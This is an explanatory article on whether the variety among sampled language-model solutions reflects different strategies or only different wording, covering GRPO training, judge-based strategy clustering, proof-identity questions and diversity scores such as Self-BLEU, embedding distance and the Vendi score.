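# Measuring whether the variety in language-model solutions is strategic or cosmetic

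## Why sample many solutions to one problem, and how can they differ?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers train such models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. A model given the same problem twice will usually produce two different solutions. Sometimes the solutions use different strategies, meaning that the main idea that makes each one work is different. Often they use the same strategy and differ only in wording, notation, layout or the order of routine steps. These differences are called surface variation. A variety score that doesn't separate surface variation from differences in strategy can be high even for a model that uses only one strategy per problem.

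The distinction matters because researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, narrows or widens what a model can do. Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning comes from this training. Both sides argue from measurements of variety, so it helps to know where the variety comes from.

### How one model produces many solutions

A model handles text as tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a single character. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length. One complete solution sampled this way is called a rollout. *From Tokens To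 Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the loop for readers without technical training.

Barolo notes that always choosing the most probable token produces dull, repetitive text. Most systems instead draw tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes the calculation, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. A higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely and the text less coherent.

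A model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn, so a single early difference can send two rollouts down separate paths. Those paths need not differ in anything important. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and every run should match. The runs produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

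Rounding caused the original texts to differ. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded sums. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The original runs produced 80 distinct texts, but the first difference between them was only in how they named the same birthplace.

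### What training does with a group of rollouts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model before this training is called the base model. A well-known example is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers had their model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, they ran the model's code against test cases. They placed no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

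Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. It compares rollouts for the same problem with one another. With a group of eight, one round on one problem goes like this:

1. The model produces eight rollouts, usually at temperature 1.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
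3. The algorithm takes each reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable.

Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too much during training. Clipping removes the incentive to move probabilities far in a single update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

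The arithmetic in step 3 has consequences that are easy to miss. These are the advantages for a group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

One reason to want variety in training is that the spread of rewards inside a group drives the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. A lone success is strongly reinforced, but when all eight rewards are equal the advantages are zero, even if every rollout failed. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes this as a dependence on diverse samples, which is right with the qualification that only rewards enter the formula. Eight failures by eight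 different strategies yield the same zero as eight copies of one failure, so strategic variety helps here only if it makes a success, or a mixture of successes and failures, more likely.

The other reason is that the update uses only rollouts the model has produced. A strategy that a model uses in 5% of its rollouts for some problem will be absent from a group of eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Guo and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem, which lowers that chance to 44%, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64, which lowers it to below 4%. A strategy that doesn't appear can't be rewarded, even if it would have worked. When it does appear and works, the checker gives it the same 1 as any other correct rollout, so the basic scheme doesn't favour a rare working strategy over a common one.

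### Several attempts, one checked answer

Variety is also useful after training. If a program can recognise a correct solution, a user can let the model try many times and keep an attempt that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in published software, and used the software's own tests to check each attempt. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%.

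Without such a checker, extra attempts help much less. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of rollouts from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics word problems, the share of problems with at least one correct rollout rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. To select a final answer, they tried taking the most common one and using a second model to score the candidates. The largest improvement from either method in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

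More attempts could raise the chance of a correct answer even if they all used the same strategy, so testing whether different strategies help requires holding the number of attempts fixed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, using competition problems chosen because each could be solved in several ways. A strong model wrote a plan for each strategy, and weaker models carried out the plans. The researchers then assembled sets of 16 solutions that followed one, two or four plans, keeping the expected quality of a single solution equal across the sets. For one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the share of problems with at least one correct solution was 69.3% with one plan and 77.0% with four. The share for which the most common answer was correct rose more, from 45.0% to 57.4%.

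That is decent evidence that strategies matter beyond the number of attempts, though the setting was favourable. The problems had several workable strategies by design, and a better model supplied the plans. When Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write its own plans, moving from one plan to four raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 84.6% to 86.7%. With supplied plans, the same change had raised GPT-4o-mini's share from 83.9% to 89.2%.

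### One counting problem, two strategies

Problem 17 of the 2019 AMC 10A, an American school competition, asks how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. Cubes of the same colour are interchangeable, and each tower leaves out one of the nine cubes. *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, an Art of Problem Solving page where competition enthusiasts collect solutions, lists two for this problem.

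The first is a bijection, a one-to-one matching. Line up all nine cubes and remove the last, and what remains is a tower of eight. Every tower arises from exactly one line of nine, because its colours show which cube is missing. So there are as many towers as there are arrangements of nine cubes. Nine distinct objects can stand in 9! orders (9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1). Swapping cubes of the same colour changes nothing, so one divides by 2!, 3! and 4!:

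9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 362,880 / 288 = 1260.

The second solution splits the problem by the colour of the cube left out. If that cube is red, the tower has 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, and there are 8!/(1! × 3! × 4!) = 280 arrangements. If it is blue, there are 8!/(2! × 2! × 4!) = 420, and if it is green, there are 8!/(2! × 3! × 3!) = 560. The total is 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260. This solution doesn't use the fact that towers of eight match lines of nine. It would also work if two cubes were left out, though with more cases. The simple matching would then fail, because the two missing cubes could stand in either order.

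A third solution starts with nine-letter words made of two R's, three B's and four G's. Deleting the final letter leaves an eight-letter word and loses no information, because counting the remaining letters shows which one is missing. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine positions for the R's, then 35 ways to choose three of the remaining seven for the B's, and the G's fill the rest, so the answer is 36 × 35 = 1260.

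This solution has no cubes, towers or factorials, and its intermediate numbers are new, but it uses the same method as the first. Both match each object of length eight to one of length nine, then count the longer ones. Real solutions vary in the same way. *2019 AMC 10A Problem 17*, from the teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, has the child build a taller tower and take off the top cube. In an output that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected for *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of strategies in competition mathematics, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro put the unused cube on top of the finished tower.

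Some solutions are harder to classify, and any count of strategies depends on these decisions. In the same study, GPT-5.4 started with all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes in three colours, subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour, and corrected for colourings it had subtracted twice. Yang and colleagues classified this under the second strategy, as a form of counting by cases. One could fairly object that the solution includes no step about which cube is left out.

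### Three questions about a set of solutions

Researchers can ask how much the texts in a set of rollouts differ, how many strategies the rollouts contain, and how many problems the model gets right.

A computer can compare two solutions by counting the words they share or by measuring the distance between their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Barolo traces the idea to a principle from linguistics, that words which appear in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Measuring this distance takes little compute, but it can mislead. Lee and colleagues show three solutions to one problem in which a pair with the same strategy scored as more different than a pair with different strategies, because the second pair used similar notation.

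Counting strategies requires a reader who can follow the mathematics, either a person or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model that receives a problem with several solutions and instructions to decide which solutions share a strategy. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in this way to sort correct solutions into groups, called strategy clusters. The number of clusters is the number of strategies.

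Success is the simplest of the three to check. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct, averaged over problems.

A high score on one of these measures does not imply a high score on another. Suppose eight rollouts for the cube problem all use the bijection, but one describes cubes, another letters and a third flags on a pole. They solve the problem with very different texts but only one strategy. If four rollouts used the bijection and four used case splits, all written to a common template, the texts would be more alike but there would be two strategies. Eight rollouts could also try eight different ideas and all fail to solve the problem because each makes an arithmetic error.

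## When do two solutions use the same strategy?

Counting the strategies in a set of solutions requires a rule for deciding when two solutions share a strategy. Some researchers describe strategies in words and let a reader decide, while others rely on a fixed list of labels or on algebra. Different rules can give different counts for the same solutions.

### Working definitions

Lee and colleagues treat two correct solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem set-up or viewpoint. Algebra and geometry are different tools. Defining an auxiliary function is a different set-up from substituting directly. Placing a figure on coordinate axes is a different viewpoint from reasoning about its lines and angles.

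The word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. In early trials, the LLM judge produced too many groups because it separated solutions over notation, formatting or an extra check at the end. Lee and colleagues therefore gave it a list of differences to ignore, including variable names, the order of steps and the level of detail, and told it to merge solutions when in doubt. They also told it that two solutions usually belong together if one sentence can explain why both work. The human annotators received the three criteria without the instruction to merge, so they and the judge used slightly different definitions.

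Yang and colleagues define a strategy by its decisive reasoning move, the step that determines the form of the argument. They list the strategies separately for each problem, so "casework" can mean different things in different problems. Their definition draws on the work of Roza Leikin, a mathematics education researcher who studies creativity using tasks in which students solve one problem in several ways, known as multiple-solution tasks.

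Education researchers often divide this kind of creativity into three parts, as *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) describes. Fluency is the number of distinct methods a student produces, flexibility is the ability to produce and move among different strategies, and originality is how unconventional and insightful a method is. A strategy count for a language model is closest to fluency and is difficult for the same reason, since someone must decide which methods repeat. Yang and colleagues are fairly strict about what counts as different, excluding procedural variations that some education studies examine, such as different ways of working through an equation.

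For computer programs, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, use a fixed list of labels at three levels. There are 13 paradigms, or broad plans, such as simulating a process step by step. There are also 64 more specific techniques and 22 data structures, which are ways of storing information, such as a list or a grid. Their collection has 7,623 programming problems, each with two human solutions that LLM judges had selected as different. The share of pairs that differ depends on which levels count:

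| What makes two programs different | Pairs that differ | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 3,276 | 43% |
| Paradigm or technique | 5,276 | 69% |
| Paradigm, technique or data structure | 6,948 | 91% |

In the other 675 pairs, the two programs have the same labels. Either the judges were wrong to select these pairs, or the labels are too coarse to show how the programs differ.

A formal rule removes the need for a judge. It suits puzzles such as Countdown, where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a program lists every valid expression for a puzzle and treats expressions as one solution if they differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products. Everyone who applies this rule gets the same count, but the rule can still disagree with a person's idea of a strategy. *SetPO* (2026), which presents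 a training method meant to preserve variety, includes these four ways to make 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3:

- 54 + (24 − 21) × 3
- (24 − 21) × 3 + 54
- 54 − (21 − 24) × 3
- 54 / 3 + 24 + 21

*SetPO* counts all four as distinct. The reordering rule leaves three, because the top two differ only in the order of a sum. The expression with 21 − 24 also works by adding 9 to 54, but it remains separate because the rule doesn't cover moving a minus sign. Most people would probably see two strategies.

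### Inclusion–exclusion and casework

The cube-tower problem from the previous section is a harder case. From the 6,561 possible colourings, GPT-5.4 subtracted the 3,489 with too many red cubes, the 1,697 with too many blue and the 577 with too many green. It then added back the overlaps, 406 with too many red and blue cubes and 56 with too many red and green:

6561 − 3489 − 1697 − 577 + 406 + 56 = 1260.

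This method is inclusion–exclusion. Yang and colleagues coded it as the same strategy as casework on the missing cube, which adds 280 + 420 + 560.

There are decent reasons to merge them. Both solutions sort colourings by how many cubes of each colour they contain. Inclusion–exclusion also needs some casework, since a natural way to find the 3,489 colourings with at least three red cubes is to count those with exactly three, exactly four and so on. Yang and colleagues' notes on this problem had already classed complementary counting (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them) as casework when it is based on cases, and the coding followed that note.

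However, casework counts only valid towers and divides them into groups that don't overlap, so it needs no correction. Inclusion–exclusion counts mostly invalid colourings, and its key step is correcting for overlaps. The two solutions share no intermediate numbers.

They also behave differently when the problem changes. If the child builds towers of five cubes and leaves out four, casework needs eleven cases. Inclusion–exclusion becomes shorter, because a tower of five can't have too many cubes of two colours at once, so the answer is 243 − 51 − 11 − 1 = 180.

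Yang and colleagues also place generating functions under casework, arguing that they encode the same cases in algebra. A generating function represents the choices for each colour as a polynomial. Multiplying the three polynomials for this problem gives terms for towers of eight that work out to 280, 420 and 560, so the justification holds. It doesn't extend to inclusion–exclusion, which never produces those three numbers.

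In the same study, Yang and colleagues also separate solutions that look more alike than these. One problem is to find the probability that a person who steps right for heads and left for tails reaches position 4 within eight coin tosses. They count casework on the total number of heads and casework on when the person first reaches 4 as two strategies. Another problem is to find the smallest positive m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². They separate solutions that write m as a + 17k and expand the fourth power from solutions that cite Hensel's lemma, a theorem based on the same kind of expansion. Starting from a = 8, both methods give k = 6 and the answer 110.

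If "decisive move" is taken literally, inclusion–exclusion should probably have its own label. The coding isn't inconsistent, because Yang and colleagues define strategies separately for each problem, but it makes a strategy a larger unit in some problems than in others. A total over many problems therefore adds up unequal units.

Lee and colleagues' definition doesn't settle the case either. Starting from all colourings could count as a different set-up, but their judge must treat two solutions as the same when in doubt. The result of the one-sentence test depends on how the sentence is worded. "Sort the colourings by how many cubes of each colour they have" covers both solutions, while "add up the towers for each missing colour" covers only the casework solution.

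The effect on the count is large. For example, five correct solutions to the cube problem could be the bijection explained with cubes, the same bijection explained with letters, casework, a generating function and inclusion–exclusion.

| Rule | Strategies among the five solutions |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the text counts | 5 |
| Each named method is a strategy | 4 |
| Generating functions belong with casework | 3 |
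| Inclusion–exclusion belongs with casework too (Yang and colleagues) | 2 |
| Each branch of mathematics is a strategy | 1 |

Suppose a model produced all five solutions before reinforcement learning, and only the bijection and casework afterwards. If each named method counts as a strategy, training removed two of the four strategies, but under Yang and colleagues' coding it removed none.

### Is there a correct level of detail?

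Logicians were asking when two proofs are the same long before language models existed. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* notes two trivial answers: when they prove the same statement, or when they have the same text. If we apply these answers to correct solutions of one problem, we count either one strategy or as many strategies as there are distinct texts. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes similar extremes for programs and calls the choice of which programs are essentially the same "really a subjective decision".

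Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no rule between the extremes is correct for algorithms. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. From 48 and 18 it gets the remainders 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Another version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which turns 48 and 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

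The subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm is slower than the division version, but a child who hasn't learned division can use it, which seems enough to make it a different algorithm. Yet mathematicians use the same name for both, and usually mean the division version, although Euclid described subtraction. Whether the two differ also depends on the level of description. On a very simple machine that writes each number as a row of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears.

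Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on what a person wants to do with them. A programmer may care about speed and memory, while a mathematician who wants to extend the algorithm cares about its underlying idea. Similarly, in the cube problem, someone who wants several attempts to fail for different reasons has grounds to separate inclusion–exclusion from casework, since the two are prone to different mistakes. Someone asking whether a model can use any idea beyond sorting towers by colour has more reason to merge them.

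The difficulty remains even with one person and one purpose. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. If each stack holds one paper, this is the mergesort algorithm. If one stack holds all the papers, it is insertion sort, which most people consider a different algorithm. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough of these small changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

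Dividing solutions cleanly into strategy clusters requires that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Judgements of sameness can break that rule, but Lee and colleagues' judge must still put every solution in exactly one group. For larger sets, it sorts batches of up to eight solutions and then compares one representative from each group. If intermediate solutions connect two strategies, the final clusters could depend on which solutions became representatives.

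The mathematician David Hilbert considered including a related question in the list of open problems he presented in Paris in 1900. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) recounts that the historian Rüdiger Thiele found this unused 24th problem in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. The problem was to find criteria of simplicity in proofs. Hilbert added that a mathematician with two proofs of the same result should work on them until each can be derived from the other, or until the different conditions and aids behind them are clear. *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) reproduces an English text in which he also wanted mathematicians to investigate the area between the two routes.

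Logicians later proposed formal tests. Dag Prawitz's test counts two proofs as the same if removing their detours leaves the same result, called a normal form. An example of a detour is proving a general lemma and then using it once, for a single case. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) applied this test to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. In a small, purpose-built proof checker, a direct version and a version with a separate lemma had the same normal form. In Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, no two versions of the same argument had the same normal form for any of the three theorems studied, so the test is too strict for proofs as people write them.

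Nikolaou also compared 19 measures of distance between proofs. Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on any finite list, adds 1 and takes a prime factor of the result, which can't be on the list. A 1955 proof by Hillel Furstenberg uses topology, the mathematics of open and closed sets. The two proofs are far apart by most measures based on their lemmas and concepts, but identical by measures based on what they compute. They produced the same prime for all 1,024 lists tested. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, both produce 211. Christian Goldbach's proof is closer to Euclid's in its concepts than Furstenberg's is, but it produces 17 from that list.

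The agreement between Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs is somewhat fragile, because Furstenberg's proof leaves open which number to extract, and with a less natural choice the two never agreed. Even so, "same concepts" and "same computation" are both reasonable standards, and they give opposite answers for these two proofs. Nikolaou recommends reporting several measures instead of a single score.

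### Comparing proofs part by part

*ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two proofs part by part instead of giving a single verdict. It first maps each proof separately into definitions, statements and steps of reasoning. Each part is tied to a passage in the original text, and links show which parts depend on which. A language model then reads descriptions of the parts in both maps and proposes matches, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Simple rules based on titles and types of result propose more matches. One part can match several, which helps when one proof is more detailed than the other. A person can then correct the maps and the matches.

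One test used two proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Claude Opus 5 wrote a proof and extracted an outline from it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a new proof from the outline. ProofDiff proposed four matches, linking the lemmas, the theorems and the proofs of each. All four had a confidence of at least 0.75, the cut-off for display. The only unmatched part was a definition of a prime number, which the second proof didn't state separately.

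Another test used two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. One proof builds a quadratic expression that can't be negative and uses its discriminant, which determines how many real roots it has. The other scales the vectors to length 1. Only two of the six proposed matches passed the cut-off, the definition that both proofs use and the statement of the theorem. Both proofs also expand a squared length that can't be negative. That match scored 0.52, below the cut-off, and a verdict of "different strategies" would have left it out.

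ProofDiff still relies on a judgement about sameness. Tsafrir and colleagues instructed the model to give proofs with materially different central methods a confidence below 0.75, so when a match falls below the cut-off, the model may already have decided that the methods differ. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from four pairs of short, AI-written proofs, and only the researchers inspected the 21 proposed matches. Counting strategies from such maps would still require deciding how much two proofs must share to count as using the same strategy.

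A strategy count is meaningful only alongside the definition of a strategy behind it, including how that definition treats doubtful cases. Researchers can compare two models under the same definition, or check whether a finding holds under several. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) does the latter for Countdown puzzles, repeating an analysis without its rule for merging equivalent expressions such as 9 × (3 + 2) and (3 + 2) × 9. Without the rule, the models covered fewer of the possible patterns as training progressed, because they settled on one of several equivalent ways to write an expression. The ranking of expression shapes by difficulty stayed the same.

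## How do the common diversity scores work?

A diversity score turns a set of solutions into one number. Most scores measure how alike the solutions are, usually in pairs, and then combine the results. The score can mislead if the averaging is crude or if the comparison responds only to wording, which no average can correct.

### Words and equations

The cheapest comparison counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Lee and colleagues use runs of two and define the distance between two solutions as

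distance = 1 − (n-grams in both) / (n-grams in either).

The phrase "count the arrangements of nine cubes", from the bijection solution to the cube-tower problem, contains five pairs of adjacent words. "Count the arrangements of eight cubes", from a casework solution, shares three of them. The two phrases contain seven different pairs, so the distance is 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57. "Write nine letters and delete the last one" also describes the bijection but shares no word pair with the first phrase, so its distance from that phrase is 1. Whole solutions give less extreme numbers because they share more routine text. The calculation uses no model and takes almost no compute.

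*Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for testing text generators, introduced Self-BLEU. It builds on BLEU, a measure of word similarity between texts. BLEU is roughly the share of a text's n-grams, usually one to four words long, that also occur in at least one reference text, with a penalty for short texts. Self-BLEU treats each solution in turn as the text and all the others as references, then averages:

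Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(solution, all other solutions).

A high Self-BLEU score means little diversity, so researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU. The running time grows with the square of the number of texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes this as prohibitive for large collections, but it isn't a problem for 16 rollouts.

Self-BLEU compares each solution with all the others at once, so one close match is enough to make a solution look redundant. Suppose a set has two copies of a bijection solution and two copies of a casework solution. Every solution has an exact copy, so Self-BLEU is 1 and the diversity score is 0, the same as for four copies of one solution. Four rewordings of the bijection solution would get a higher diversity score. Averaging BLEU over separate pairs avoids this problem because pairs with different strategies then raise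 the diversity score.

Another score, made for mathematics, uses a program to extract all the equations in a set of solutions and divides the number of distinct equations by the total. In the cube problem, the bijection explained with cubes has the equation 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1260, and the version with letters has 36 × 35 = 1260. If only exact matches count as repeats, these two solutions score 1, the maximum, although they use the same strategy. A set with two copies of the cube version and two copies of the four-equation casework solution has two strategies but scores 0.5, because only five of its ten equations are distinct.

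The share of distinct equations can register a new calculation but not the reason for it, which a solution usually gives in prose.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings are supposed to get past wording. The usual comparison is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and not on their lengths:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. For the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The score for a set is the mean distance over all pairs of solutions, and a set of 16 solutions has 120 pairs. Most of the computation is in running the embedding model once per solution.

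A single embedding has to represent everything in a solution, including the restated problem, the arithmetic and the style. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, embedded long solutions to 100 problems and found most of the 8,986 pairwise distances between 0.00 and 0.04. One problem asked for the constant term of

(x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² − 2x − 1)(x² + 4x + 3).

One solution expanded the whole expression, while another multiplied only the constant terms, which gives 1 × (−2) + (−1) × 3 = −5. The distance between the two solutions was 0.015, slightly below the median for all pairs.

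Averaging the distances over all pairs can also obscure a single distinct solution. If seven of eight solutions are identical and the eighth is at distance 1 from them, only 7 of the 28 pairs differ, so the mean is 0.25. Ju and colleagues wanted to find problems where at least one solution differed from the rest, so they calculated each solution's average distance from the others and kept the largest, which is 1 in this example.

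Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, separate three things that people mean by diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are. For solutions, these would be the number of strategies, how evenly a model uses them and how different they are. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one of the three, for example with the number of topics rising from 10 to 50, and checked whether each of 21 scores ranked the sets correctly.

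No score responded to only one component, so a rise in any score doesn't show which component changed. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives, and Su and colleagues advise against it. Its results also varied with the embedding model: it was weak on variety and balance with one model and reasonable on both with another. The advice may not carry over to reasoning, since the tests used single sentences sorted by topic, which are very different from 16 solutions to the same problem.

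### Steps of reasoning and the structure of programs

Ju and colleagues' own score, Reasoning Path Divergence, compares summaries instead of full texts. It has three stages:

1. A language model reduces each solution to between three and five steps. Its instructions are to leave out particular numbers but name the method. "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" is too concrete and "use a formula" too vague, while "combine the individual rates to find the total work rate" is about right.
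2. An embedding model computes an embedding for each step.
3. For each step of the shorter summary, a program finds the closest step in the longer one by cosine distance. The score is the average of these smallest distances.

If a three-step summary has closest matches at distances 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, the score is 0.20. The two solutions to the constant-term problem scored 0.259, higher than about 87% of pairs. Summarising and embedding took 1.68 seconds per solution on two graphics processors, compared with 0.91 seconds for embedding the full text.

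Because each step is matched to its closest counterpart, the order of steps doesn't affect the score, and a more detailed retelling of the same solution scores low. But steps that appear only in the longer summary have no effect. If a five-step solution contains all three steps of a shorter one plus a decisive new idea, the distance can be zero. When the summaries have equal length, the formula treats the first as the shorter, so swapping the solutions can change the score. Averaging also shrinks the effect of a single important difference. If a decisive step has a distance of 0.6 and the other three steps are shared, the score is only 0.15.

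Even a high score needs interpretation, as another of Ju and colleagues' examples shows. The problem involves the equation ax = x³ + 1. One solution writes a as (x³ + 1)/x and sets the derivative of that expression to zero, and the other finds where the line y = ax is tangent to the curve y = x³ + 1. The pair scored 0.274, higher than about 90% of pairs, yet both conditions simplify to 2x³ = 1. Lee and colleagues' definition could count the geometric viewpoint as a different strategy, while someone interested in the underlying condition would probably see only one strategy.

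Software can extract a program's structure directly, for example as a program dependency graph. Each node in the graph is a piece of code, such as a statement. A data dependence arrow means that one statement uses a value from another, and a control dependence arrow means that a condition decides whether a statement runs. Jangra and Muresan extracted these graphs from C++ programs, then replaced the programmer's variable names with one placeholder and all numbers with another, so that renaming a variable would not change the graph.

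They compared graphs with a Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel. Each node starts with a label for its code. In each round, every node gets a new label that combines its old label with its neighbours' labels. After three rounds, a label describes the code up to three arrows away. Two graphs are similar if they contain many of the same labels in similar numbers. The comparison is fast enough that Jangra and Muresan used it, alongside an embedding model, to filter a very large collection before paying for LLM judges.

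A dependency graph records how a program is built, which doesn't always reflect its strategy. A loop and a function that calls itself can carry out the same search but have different graphs. Hiding the numbers can also make different programs look alike, such as one that halves a range at each step and one that divides it by ten.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) combines similarities differently, using a method from ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species. Two equally common species count as 2, but if one makes up 90% of the animals, the effective number is only 1.38. To calculate it, ecologists multiply each species' share by the natural logarithm of that share, add the results, and reverse the sign. This gives the entropy, and e raised to that power is the effective number.

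Solutions don't come with species labels, so Friedman and Dieng start from pairwise similarities. For n solutions, they build an n × n matrix K with 1s on the diagonal and the similarity of solutions i and j in row i, column j. They divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and take the place of the species' shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. If the solutions form groups whose members are identical, and different groups have nothing in common, there is one nonzero eigenvalue per group, equal to the group's share of the set. The score then exactly equals the effective number of species. The score ranges from 1, when all solutions are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

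Suppose four solutions use two strategies, with two identical solutions per strategy and zero similarity between strategies. Multiplying K by (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (2, 2, 0, 0), and multiplying it by (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 2, 2), so two of its eigenvalues are 2, and the others are 0. Dividing by 4 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2.00.

Now suppose the four solutions are rewordings of one strategy, and every pair has similarity 0.7. Multiplying (1, 1, 1, 1) by K gives (3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1), so one eigenvalue is 3.1. Multiplying (1, −1, 0, 0) by K scales it by 0.3, and there are three independent directions like that, so the other three eigenvalues are 0.3. Dividing by 4 gives 0.775 and three values of 0.075. The entropy is 0.198 + 3 × 0.194 = 0.780, so the score is e^0.780, or about 2.18, which is higher than the score for the set with two strategies.

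The cause is the three small eigenvalues. Each rewording adds a little variation in its own direction, and entropy gives these small contributions considerable weight. At the same similarity, the score rises to 2.96 with eight rewordings and 3.88 with sixteen, though the strategy never changes. Partly for this reason, Vendi scores are comparable only between sets of equal size, and Jangra and Muresan matched the number of solutions when they compared groups of models with human programmers.

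Other ways of combining the same similarities rank the two sets differently:

| Score | Two strategies, each solution repeated | One strategy, four rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.30 |
| Log-determinant | −26.2 | −2.5 |
| *SetPO* score | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Vendi score of order 2 | 2.00 | 1.62 |

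Su and colleagues recommend the distance to the nearest neighbour, but it falls to zero here because every solution in the two-strategy set has a copy. The log-determinant is the logarithm of the determinant of K. That determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, and any exact duplicate reduces it to zero. The score therefore adds a tiny number (here 0.000001) to K's diagonal so that the logarithm exists. *SetPO* averages −ln(1 + m) over the solutions, where m is a solution's average similarity to the others, so a solution that is more similar to the others contributes less.

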